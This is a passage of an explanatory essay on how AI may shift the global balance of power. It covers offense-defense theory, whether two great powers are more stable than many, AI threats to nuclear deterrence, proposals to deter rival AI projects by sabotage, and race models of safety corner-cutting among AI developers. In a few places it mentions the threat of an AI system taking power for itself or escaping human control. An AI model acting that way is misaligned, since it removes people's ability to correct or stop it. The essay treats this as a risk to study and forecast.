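Most of history resembles the top right-hand world. Attacking was usually harder than defending, and although fortresses were clearly defensive because they could not move, the armies that supported them could also invade. Anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive, can also support an attack. Egypt depended on them to protect its advancing troops when it attacked Israel in 1973.

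### Did leaders misjudge the balance in 1914?

Jervis places Europe before the First World War close to the worst of the four worlds, but only because its leaders wrongly believed their weapons favored attack. Bismarck's quick victories had led them to expect another short war, and once war seemed likely, each side hurried to attack. But trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage. In the 1930s Britain and France expected defense to dominate again, but in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks.

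*The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber 2007) disputes this account of 1914. Lieber argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Jack Snyder, whose work had helped establish the older account, replied in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008).

If Lieber is right, Germany attacked even though its leaders knew that a quick victory was unlikely. That would weaken the theory that strong defense keeps the peace. It would do less to weaken the idea that strong defense preserves the poles, because Germany failed to conquer its main rivals in the west despite four years of fighting.

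*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) had already questioned the wider theory by examining railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favors attack or defense, but that beliefs about which it favors have little effect on the likelihood of war. Tanks show the limits of the usual rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. They led the German breakthrough in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve might have cut it off.

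Scholars even disagree about whether strong offense makes war more or less likely. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model in which peace is the only outcome when offense is weak enough, and war is the only outcome when it is strong enough. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997 draft) argues that the historical record of changes in military technology and organization suggests the reverse of the conventional view that strong offense makes war more likely. One possible reason is that strong offense makes the result of a war less predictable, so a cautious leader might avoid starting one.

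Critics also say that nobody can measure the ratio. According to *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021), some analysts therefore count casualties, or the attacker's losses per unit of territory. Others disagree about whether the balance should include only technology or also geography, alliances and domestic politics, and a definition that includes everything can explain any war after it has happened.

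Glaser and Kaufmann reply that analysts can estimate the balance if they specify the attacker's goals and assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible, so a general's blunder does not change it. Blagden defends the concept more modestly. He thinks the balance influences whether a state that already has a reason to fight expects an attack to work, but does not give it that reason. He also warns that studying only the wars that occurred is misleading, since in each of them at least one side thought the odds were good enough.

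This more modest version is enough to address whether several powers can survive. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the ratio for a war between states with advanced AI, and history gives little reason to trust leaders who think they know it.

### When both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defense can also change as both sides spend more, so a single ratio may not describe it. A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may stop him. Doubling the defender's spending can therefore more than double its effect.

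Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of this. In one of them, a piece of software contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

S = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker can use any it finds that the defender has not. If each side has the resources to find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. The number rises to 2.5 if each can find five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but eventually the defender finds them all.

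In their model of an invasion, the attack similarly fails once both armies are large enough. The border has ten crossings, each with room for only one unit of troops from each side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at the point of attack. If both sides have two units, the defender puts 0.2 of a unit at each crossing. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two crossings, loses 0.4 of a unit at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If both sides have five units, the defender has half a unit at every crossing, which is enough to stop the single unit that fits there.

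Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception made Germany spread its forces among many possible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber the defenders on the beaches they chose. If both armies had been much larger, Germany might have defended every plausible site properly. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

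The pattern does not hold for every weapon. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90% of the time, the number of missiles that get through rises from one in an attack of ten to 100 in an attack of 1,000. Even unlimited interceptors could not form a solid wall, because they would get in one another's way. Larger arsenals on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker.

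These models are deliberately simple. The software model assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search, but real developers add flaws all the time. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

### How AI could change the balance

AI's effect on attack and defense is already most visible in software. Cotra writes that AI systems can now discover a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, and that developers have to rely on AI to find and patch them fast enough. Attackers can use similar tools to find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of such automation ambiguous, but they expect it to favor defenders in the long run if the tools become good enough to find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

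The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, a hospital stays vulnerable until it installs the update that fixes the flaw. AI could help with this too, by testing and installing updates automatically.

Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so developers with access to the best models have some time to fix flaws before attackers using open models can find them. This delay does not protect against the owner of the best model. In the example with ten flaws, an attacker who finds all ten can use the eight that the defender misses and leaves unfixed.

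Cotra worries that a company could reach such a position during an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research more and more. Everyone else would then need the company's own AI to protect them from the company. The scaling argument offers some hope, since a defender who fixes every flaw is safe however far ahead the attacker is. But this holds only if the weaker AI can recognize every flaw the stronger one can, which seems unlikely if it is much weaker.

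Until recently, stealing data or shutting down a power grid fell far short of conquering a country. If every military comes to depend on AI, as Cotra expects, an attack on software could come much closer to defeating an army.

Drones may help defenders hold territory even if they make individual targets harder to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that growing swarms will at first favor the attacker of a ship or base. Defensive drones might eventually fill the air around the target. Unlike interceptor missiles, they can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but it is uncertain whether this defense would work.

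However, an invasion fleet can also be attacked. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could strengthen Taiwan's defense against China by increasing the attacker's losses and making its forces harder to supply. A weaker country can thus use anti-ship weapons to prevent a conquest. The advantage depends on Taiwan buying drones cheaply, continuing to produce them under pressure and adapting its military doctrine. China also has a very large drone industry, so cheap drones don't automatically favor the smaller side.

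Biological weapons fit the theory less well, because they could kill enormous numbers of people without taking any territory. A contagious disease might also spread to the attacker's own population, which makes it a poor tool for a state that wants to rule its neighbors, but it might still destroy one or more major powers. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests asking how completely defenses could cover the population. Defense would have to protect almost everyone, through measures such as early detection, vaccines and clean indoor air, and the gaps would be largest in the poorest countries. AI could speed up all of these measures but also make weapons easier to build, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

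Defending against such threats could also make a country's own rulers harder to remove from within. Forethought points out that widespread surveillance would help rulers both prevent attacks with easily available bioweapons and stay in power. Cotra similarly suggests that drones that can hunt down individuals might force societies to accept AI surveillance and drone police.

### Threats to nuclear retaliation

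Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual roles of offensive and defensive weapons. No country can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so nuclear powers deter one by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities in return. Missiles that can survive a first strike therefore help a country defend itself. A shield around its cities can make it easier for that country to attack others, because it no longer has to fear retaliation.

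Jervis thought missile submarines were especially good for stability because they are hard to find and one side's submarines cannot easily destroy the other's. Each side can therefore build as many as it wants without forcing the other to respond. He warned that effective methods of hunting submarines would undermine that stability. Even a country that developed them only to protect its own population could frighten its rival, which could not be sure of its intentions.

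AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack by finding submarines and mobile launchers in large amounts of sensor data, improving missile defense or helping attackers break into command systems. The first two methods would have to work almost perfectly to prevent retaliation. If an attacker had an independent 98% chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear weapons, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13% (0.98^100), so the victim would probably have at least one left.

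The chances might not be independent, though. A flaw in a shared command system could disable every weapon at once, and one breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet. Variety may help, since a country with submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles under separate controls is harder to disarm all at once. The danger also begins before any method of disarming a country works, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent may try to stop the rival project responsible.

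A country with a smaller nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger one from conquering it, so nuclear weapons currently help keep the world multipolar. If one power could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation while keeping its own weapons, the others would lose this protection, and their spending on conventional forces might not make up for it.

### Strong enough to survive, weak enough to correct

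A balance of power can survive even when attack is cheaper than defense, as long as the threatened powers cooperate. Suppose that five powers each spend $100 billion on their forces and face the same cost ratio, *r*. If nobody helps the victim, one power can conquer another when *r* is below 1. If the other four defend themselves together, the attacker faces $400 billion of defenses and can win only when *r* is below 1/4.

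States may not be able to form an alliance in time if wars are short. Easy conquest therefore makes help more necessary and also harder to organize. Jervis notes that three coalitions against Napoleon fell apart before he was defeated.

The other powers can also combine to overthrow a dangerous regime. Four of them together have $400 billion, so they can defeat the fifth when *r* is below 4. In general, with *n* equal powers, no power can conquer another alone but all the rest can defeat any one of them if

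1 < r < n − 1

With five powers, this range runs from 1 to 4, but with three only from 1 to 2. The range is narrower in practice, since countries must keep some forces at home. It is also safer for *r* to be well above 1, because a power that somehow absorbed one of its neighbors would have $200 billion and could then conquer the others one at a time if *r* were below 2.

The upper limit describes what a united coalition could do, but coalitions usually attempt less. Jervis observes that coalitions of roughly equal powers usually defend the existing order, because fear holds allies together better than the hope of gain, and allies who conquer together may quarrel over what they win. A bad regime that leaves its neighbors alone may therefore have little to fear from them, even at a moderate ratio.

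Strong defenses can also help a bad regime that threatens its neighbors. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies, because they would see that France could no longer enter Germany. Although the fortifications were defensive, they made it harder for France to protect its allies.

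When defense is much easier than attack, every power is secure and none can correct another by force. Jervis thought that the safest of his four worlds would "tend to freeze the distribution of values". He presumably meant things states want, such as territory and influence, but a government that cannot lose its territory can also keep its moral values in force there. Forethought notes that new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, so no defensive advantage in the past lasted forever.

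Trade, migration and the example of other countries could still change a country that nobody could invade. But Jervis doubts that nonmilitary pressure is often strong enough to threaten a major state's vital interests, and a regime can block much of it by closing its borders. Caplan's totalitarian dilemma depends on regimes that do this eventually becoming too weak to resist their neighbors. If defense were easy enough, such a regime could keep its borders closed indefinitely, even as it fell further behind.

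## Are two great powers more stable than many?

With five equal powers, four can sometimes join to overthrow a dangerous fifth even when none could do it alone. A world with only two powers lacks this safeguard. But since the 1960s some political scientists have argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. If they are right, having the safeguard may also mean having more war.

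### Peace and survival

"Stable" can mean that major wars do not happen, or that the great powers survive and none of them comes to dominate. Deutsch and Singer (1964) combined the two, defining stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential features, with no dominant nation, most members surviving and no large-scale war (quoted in the blog post *deutsch and singer multiple power*, 2008). Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the two-power view, changed his definition over time. According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, Waltz counted both durability and peaceful adjustment as stability in 1964, dropped the requirement of peace in 1979, and called his earlier usage a mistake in 1993.

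Peace between great powers and the survival of rivals do not always go together. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but left two rival superpowers. The Soviet Union dissolved without a great-power war, and only one superpower remained. Lock-in depends mostly on whether rivals survive, but peace also matters because a big enough war can eliminate them.

A world with two great powers is more fragile than a world with many, in the sense that a single collapse leaves only one. Suppose each power has a 20% chance of collapsing in a given century, independently of the others, and no new power replaces it. With two powers, the chance that at most one is left by the end of the century is 36%. With five, it is less than 1%. The real risk with five is higher than this because collapses are not independent. A power that absorbs a neighbor becomes a greater danger to the rest.

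Political scientists also set a high standard for what counts as a pole. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) defines a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the world's resources and excels in every kind of strength, from population to military power. France and North Korea fall far short of this, yet Monteiro counts both among the states whose nuclear weapons can deter even the United States. A world that scholars call unipolar may therefore still contain several governments that nobody can safely overthrow. This matters because preventing lock-in depends more on states' ability to refuse orders than on their ability to lead.

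### Clear threats or divided attention

Waltz's 1964 article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, took the Cold War as its model. Each superpower knew where the main threat came from, and each could deter the other with its own forces. Because neither needed its allies to survive, each could restrain them, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Leaders have more to misjudge when there are more powers. Waltz (2000) wrote that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of states grows, and that it is hard to estimate how well a coalition will hold together.

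The outbreak of war in 1914 shows the danger of needing allies. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* describes how Germany, which felt surrounded, gave its only European ally, Austria-Hungary, a free hand against Serbia. Russia mobilized in response, Germany put its war plan into action, and most of Europe was soon fighting. Germany could not easily abandon Austria-Hungary, whereas the United States could safely disappoint Britain and France.

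Deutsch and Singer drew the opposite conclusion from the same complexity. With only two camps, every dispute sets the same opponents against each other. With several powers, an enemy on one issue may be an ally on another, which gives both a reason to limit the quarrel. In the 1960s, for example, Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen but were both hostile to Israel. Wayman adds that leaders can exploit such ties, since a government in trouble on one issue may inflame another to split its opponents.

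Deutsch and Singer also argued that a country with many rivals can give each of them only part of its attention, which slows arms races. Their argument competes with a simple fact about numbers. Among *n* powers there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs that could go to war, so there is one pair with two powers and there are ten with five. If each power divides its attention equally, each rival gets a share of 1/(n − 1). Whether the total danger rises or falls depends on how the danger within a pair changes with attention. It might be proportional to the share of attention. Or, if an arms race needs each side to react to the other, it might be proportional to the two shares multiplied together.

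| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total danger if proportional to attention | Total danger if proportional to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Under the first assumption, five powers are two and a half times as dangerous as two, and under the second they are safer. We cannot tell from theory alone which assumption is closer to the truth. Deutsch and Singer expected even a multipolar balance to destroy itself in the long run, though they thought two tight blocs were considerably less stable. They hoped that a move toward more powers would allow time to find a better basis for world order.

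As the Cold War was ending, the political scientist John Mearsheimer applied Waltz's side of the argument to Europe. In *Back to the Future* (1990), he argued that the long peace there was due to there being two roughly equal military powers and to their nuclear weapons. He expected major crises to become more likely once the superpowers withdrew.

Three powers may be a special case. If they are equal and one tries to conquer another, the third has to help the victim, because it could not match the winner's combined resources afterwards. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner concluded that such a system should be peaceful and that no power would disappear. But Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that systems of three powers are the most prone to war, because any cooperation between two of them threatens the existence of the third, which has no other potential ally.

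Motin gives an example in which three powers have strengths of 9, 6 and 3. If the strongest joins the weakest to destroy the middle power, the strongest ends up with 13 and the weakest with 5, since the stronger partner takes most of the spoils. If the two weaker powers destroy the strongest, the middle power ends up with 12 and the weakest with 6. The two weaker powers therefore do better by combining against the strongest. But either war leaves only two powers of unequal strength, so the weakest has the most to gain from keeping all three in existence.

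Motin's evidence comes from the successor kingdoms of Alexander the Great's empire in the third century BCE and from China in the third and sixth centuries CE. He counts only "central wars", which involve most of the great powers and threaten the survival of at least one, partly because records of smaller wars are poor. Both Chinese periods ended with a single dynasty reuniting the country, which suggests that three poles are unlikely to last, although united China was unusually easy to restore.

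### One dominant power

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, went further than Waltz and argued that a world with one dominant power is both durable and peaceful. In his view, the American lead was too large for any state to challenge for many decades. Other major powers would therefore avoid provoking the United States, and the fight over leadership that had caused earlier great wars would not recur. The United States could also calm local rivalries by guaranteeing its allies' security. Waltz and others had instead expected new great powers to rise and restore a balance soon after the Soviet collapse.

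Monteiro objects that this peace is only an absence of war between great powers, which is impossible by definition when there is just one. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of American history but account for more than a quarter of the country's time at war. A dominant power can attack weaker states without fearing another of its own size. If it withdraws from the world, the weaker states may fight each other. Monteiro claims only that having a single great power produces wars of its own, not that it is worse than having two or several.

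Wohlforth found lasting American dominance reassuring because it discouraged challengers, but for anyone worried about lock-in, that is also a concern, since a bad order would protect itself the same way. Still, a single superpower is not yet a singleton. Monteiro's definition of unipolarity requires that other states keep considerable freedom of action. If the leading power could control how all the others behaved abroad, he would call it a hegemon. The danger lies in the move from unipolarity to hegemony, and American dominance after 1991 never became hegemony in this sense.

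### What the wars show

According to Levy's *War and Peace* (2017), great powers fought one another about once a decade over the past five centuries, but only three times in the twentieth century and arguably never since 1945. There were several great powers for most of that period, so having only one or two seems more stable. But the effect of their number is hard to separate from the effect of nuclear weapons, which appeared in the same year that two superpowers replaced Europe's many powers.

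Wayman tested the theories of Waltz and of Deutsch and Singer with data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965. His main argument was that "bipolar" had been used both for power concentrated in two states and for alliances that divide states into two camps. One can occur without the other. During the Second World War there were two camps but several strong powers, and by the early 1970s there were two superpowers but looser camps. Over the period he studied, the correlation between his measures of the two was only 0.01.

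Wayman classified a period as bipolar in power if the two strongest states had more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. By this standard, power was bipolar about two-thirds of the time. Wars involving a major power were not significantly more common in the multipolar third, but they were bigger. Three-quarters of them were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars in bipolar periods were small. Wayman measured size in nation-months, which add up the months each country fought, rather than in deaths.

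Wayman measured the polarity of alliances by dividing the number of blocs and unattached powers by the total number of major powers. In the twentieth century, a shift toward more separate groups was associated with less war over the following five years (correlation −0.56). In the nineteenth century, it was associated with more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century may have led states to leave their alliances to keep their options open and also led to war, but he did not test this. He concluded that Waltz could be right about power while Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances.

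Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had reached the opposite result about alliances. He counted pairs of groups using the formula n(n − 1)/2 and found more war after the number of pairs rose, with a correlation of 0.52. The two results differ largely because Bueno de Mesquita included every state. His data for 1960 contained a group of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to ten other groups raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. Wayman's focus on major powers seems more sensible here, but the disagreement shows that the results depend heavily on the method of counting.

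Wayman's own classification is also open to doubt. He classes two-thirds of 150 years, about a century, as bipolar. Only two decades of his data come after 1945, so he must have counted roughly 80 years before then as bipolar. Ikenberry and colleagues say scholars largely agree that there were four or more poles in that period. His result may show that wars are smaller when the two strongest states are well ahead of the rest, which is not quite the same as having only two great powers.

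Ted Hopf (1991) compared two periods in European history. Europe had several great powers from 1495 to 1521, but from 1521 to 1559 the Habsburg and Ottoman empires were stronger than the others. War was about equally frequent in both periods. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* reports that Hopf attributed this to an unchanged balance between attack and defense. The comparison is useful because it involves no nuclear weapons, though it covers only one transition in one region.

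More recent research has not settled the question. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) concludes from the academic literature that wars are more common when there are several powers, but that the extra wars tend to be civil wars and small conflicts, not wars between great powers. This is in tension with Wayman's finding that multipolar wars were large. Both could be true if multipolar periods have many small wars within or between lesser powers and an occasional enormous war between major ones.

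All these studies rest on few independent cases. Wayman measured every five years, but consecutive measurements mostly describe the same powers, and the two world wars strongly affect the result. The Cold War is the only modern case that nearly everyone accepts as bipolar. The classification of older cases depends on definitions. Many scholars treat Athens and Sparta as two poles that fought a ruinous war, but Wayman uses their war as an example of multipolar danger because both cities depended on their allies. The Stimson Center found three analyses that each classified the world of 1919 differently, one of them as unipolar.

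The evidence is too weak to say that a system of two great powers is more peaceful than a system of five. It gives even less support to the idea that a two-power system lasts longer. The Soviet-American balance lasted about 45 years, while Europe had several great powers for centuries, although which states were great powers changed and some disappeared.

### Is AI a contest between two countries?

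Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the AI world is bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. In 2024 American organizations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%.

These figures could also describe one dominant power. The Stimson Center notes that quantitative studies usually classify a system as unipolar when one state has half of the relevant resources, and the American share of computing power was well above half. The gap in model capability is much smaller. The best open-weight models come mainly from China and trail the leading American models by only months. A fivefold advantage in computing power has evidently not produced a long lead so far, perhaps because published research and released models let followers copy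 much of what the leader has learned.

Computing power might matter more if AI could run most of a country's research and armed forces. If military strength came to depend on computing power alone, a country outmatched five to one would be safe only if defense took no more than a fifth of the computing power that attack did. Nuclear weapons make China far safer than that calculation implies, as long as it can still retaliate.

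Several other governments hope to become AI powers, including the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. Segal doubts that they can if the best models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and money. He warns that they might never catch up once AI can improve AI.

It is also unclear whether to count countries or companies as the great powers. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government budgeted about $3.3 billion for nondefense AI research in 2025. But the government still has power over these companies. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, even while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

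Scholars also disagree about the wider balance of power. The Stimson Center describes "unbalanced multipolarity", with two leaders and increasingly capable middle powers. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was still unipolar. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer counts Russia as a third great power, and India's World reports that he dates the new multipolar period from 2017. Motin also counts Russia, citing its large army, arms industry and nuclear arsenal. Russia has little frontier AI capability, so a world with three military powers could have only two AI powers. If military strength comes to depend on AI, the number of AI powers will eventually matter more.

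The two leading AI powers have begun to discuss the risks. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. They agreed less on wider rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

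A safety agreement is easier to reach with two leading countries than with many, because only two have to agree. But those two could also agree to prevent other countries from catching up.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports the views of more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent its governance would be. They split almost evenly on concentration, with 46% expecting only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models and 54% expecting that ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so most leaned clearly to one side.

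The respondents agreed much more about governance. Over 80% gave coherence a score below 50, and the average was 32. More than 60% said that a serious accident or the nationalization of a leading AI company would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% said that a major open model release would spread them. They were divided on a binding treaty, which 43% expected to concentrate capabilities. The Council suggests that the 43% may have been thinking of nuclear arms control, which limits how many countries have nuclear weapons.

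The survey is a good guide to how foreign policy experts disagree but a weak forecast, and many respondents reported low confidence. Its two outcomes, "two to three" actors and "dozens", also leave out a world with six or eight frontier developers, which is close to the present one. An actor could be a company, so "two to three" might mean two countries or three companies in California.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

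If one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals might try to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that this threat could preserve the balance of power. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would have little to gain from trying to dominate others with superintelligent AI, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project.

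The rivals could respond in steps, beginning with spying and then using hidden cyberattacks to sabotage a model's training. If that failed, they could openly attack power stations or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. AI projects are vulnerable to such attacks because they need large, fragile sites full of expensive chips.

Deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with hidden missile submarines can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because afterwards the rival may be able to block any attack. This gives each side a reason to strike early. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued in a 2025 response that threats of preventive attack could make the competition less stable.

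A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. The raid destroyed the reactor and did not start a wider war, but Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in greater secrecy and with more resources. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data center would hit the home territory of a nuclear power.

Detection is another weakness. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that outsiders can watch construction and electricity use more easily than progress in algorithms, and better algorithms may let a project advance without new buildings. Outsiders might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project by mistake. Faster AI research could also leave them less time to detect a project. If a rival has a 30% chance each month of discovering a secret project, it has a 12% chance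 of missing one that takes six months and a 49% chance of missing one that takes two.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics that deterrence does not require perfect detection or exact red lines, which the Cold War also lacked. A government may hold back if it thinks discovery is fairly likely and the response would be damaging. That answer is reasonable for a cautious government but less convincing for one that believes coming second means losing everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to make escalation less likely, such as building data centers far from cities, telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections.

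The threat of sabotage maintains a balance of power only while both sides are vulnerable to it. A country with better AI could defend its own data centers more effectively and sabotage its rival's more easily, so it might use sabotage to preserve its lead. Hidden or widely scattered computing would also weaken the threat. Deterrence may therefore fail once one side is far enough ahead to need stopping.

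More powers would make a secret bid for dominance harder to hide. If each rival independently had a 60% chance of discovering the bid, the chance that at least one would discover it would be 60% with two powers and 97% with five. But more powers would also create more opportunities for a mistaken attack. Each power can misjudge every other, so there are two possible mistakes with two powers and 20 with five. If each mistake independently had a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one unnecessary attack would be about 4% with two powers and 33% with five.

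## Does competition between powers or firms make catastrophe more likely?

Having more rivals can increase the risk of unintended disasters as well as mistaken attacks, because rivals developing a dangerous technology may neglect safety to save time. A large enough disaster would be as final as a permanent dictatorship, since people could not recover from extinction or, probably, from an AI system that had taken power for itself.

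### A race between AI teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

c − s

finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

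A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The enmity *e* is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, none of them knows how capable anyone is (itself included), and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains seε/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those are 1/*n* of all cases, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

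s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if this comes to 1 or more. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. A higher μ makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Knowledge of rivals' progress also increases the danger. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. If the lead is Δ, its safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With any more than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. When μ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

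| Enmity | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in the last case because they shrink the average lead, from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. The leading AI companies of 2026 resemble this version of the model, since they are only months apart and public tests show roughly where each one stands.

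More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk of catastrophe falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e*. The model also assumes that teams neglect safety only in order to win, so a team without rivals would take every precaution. A real monopolist might still cause a disaster through ignorance, overconfidence or impatience, so the model covers only the danger that competition adds.

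### Repeated choices

Later researchers replaced the single choice of safety level with a series of choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams repeatedly decide whether to follow safety procedures. Teams that ignore the procedures save money and move faster, but the more often they do so, the more likely they are to suffer a setback. In the basic model the setback hurts only the careless team, so the model fits a faulty product better than an AI that escapes human control.

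In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to maintain a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has sped up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams could not agree to slow down, the risk was lowest when capabilities were unknown. Secrecy may therefore make a race less dangerous if nobody can stop it, while also making races harder to stop.

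The same review describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. This gives a different reason to worry about having more competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game where unsafe development was faster. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making at a company, but the result suggests that a developer desperate to catch up may be more dangerous than the leader.

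Governments could reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They could do so without being extremely hostile to the rival. Suppose a government can either win by accepting a risk *r* of disaster or let a rival win safely and lose a fraction *e* of everything it values. Racing is worth 1 − *r* to it and holding back is worth 1 − *e*, so it races whenever *r* is less than *e*. If *e* is a fifth, it will accept a risk of up to 20%. If it also expects the rival to run a 20% risk of disaster, holding back is worth only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and it will accept a risk of up to 36%.

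### When one actor is enough

A harmful step does not need a race if any one of many actors can take it alone. Suppose each of *n* actors independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 9.6% with ten actors and 63% with 100. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Their actors all mean well, but each has to estimate whether an action, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic by chance. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more mistaken that actor is likely to be.

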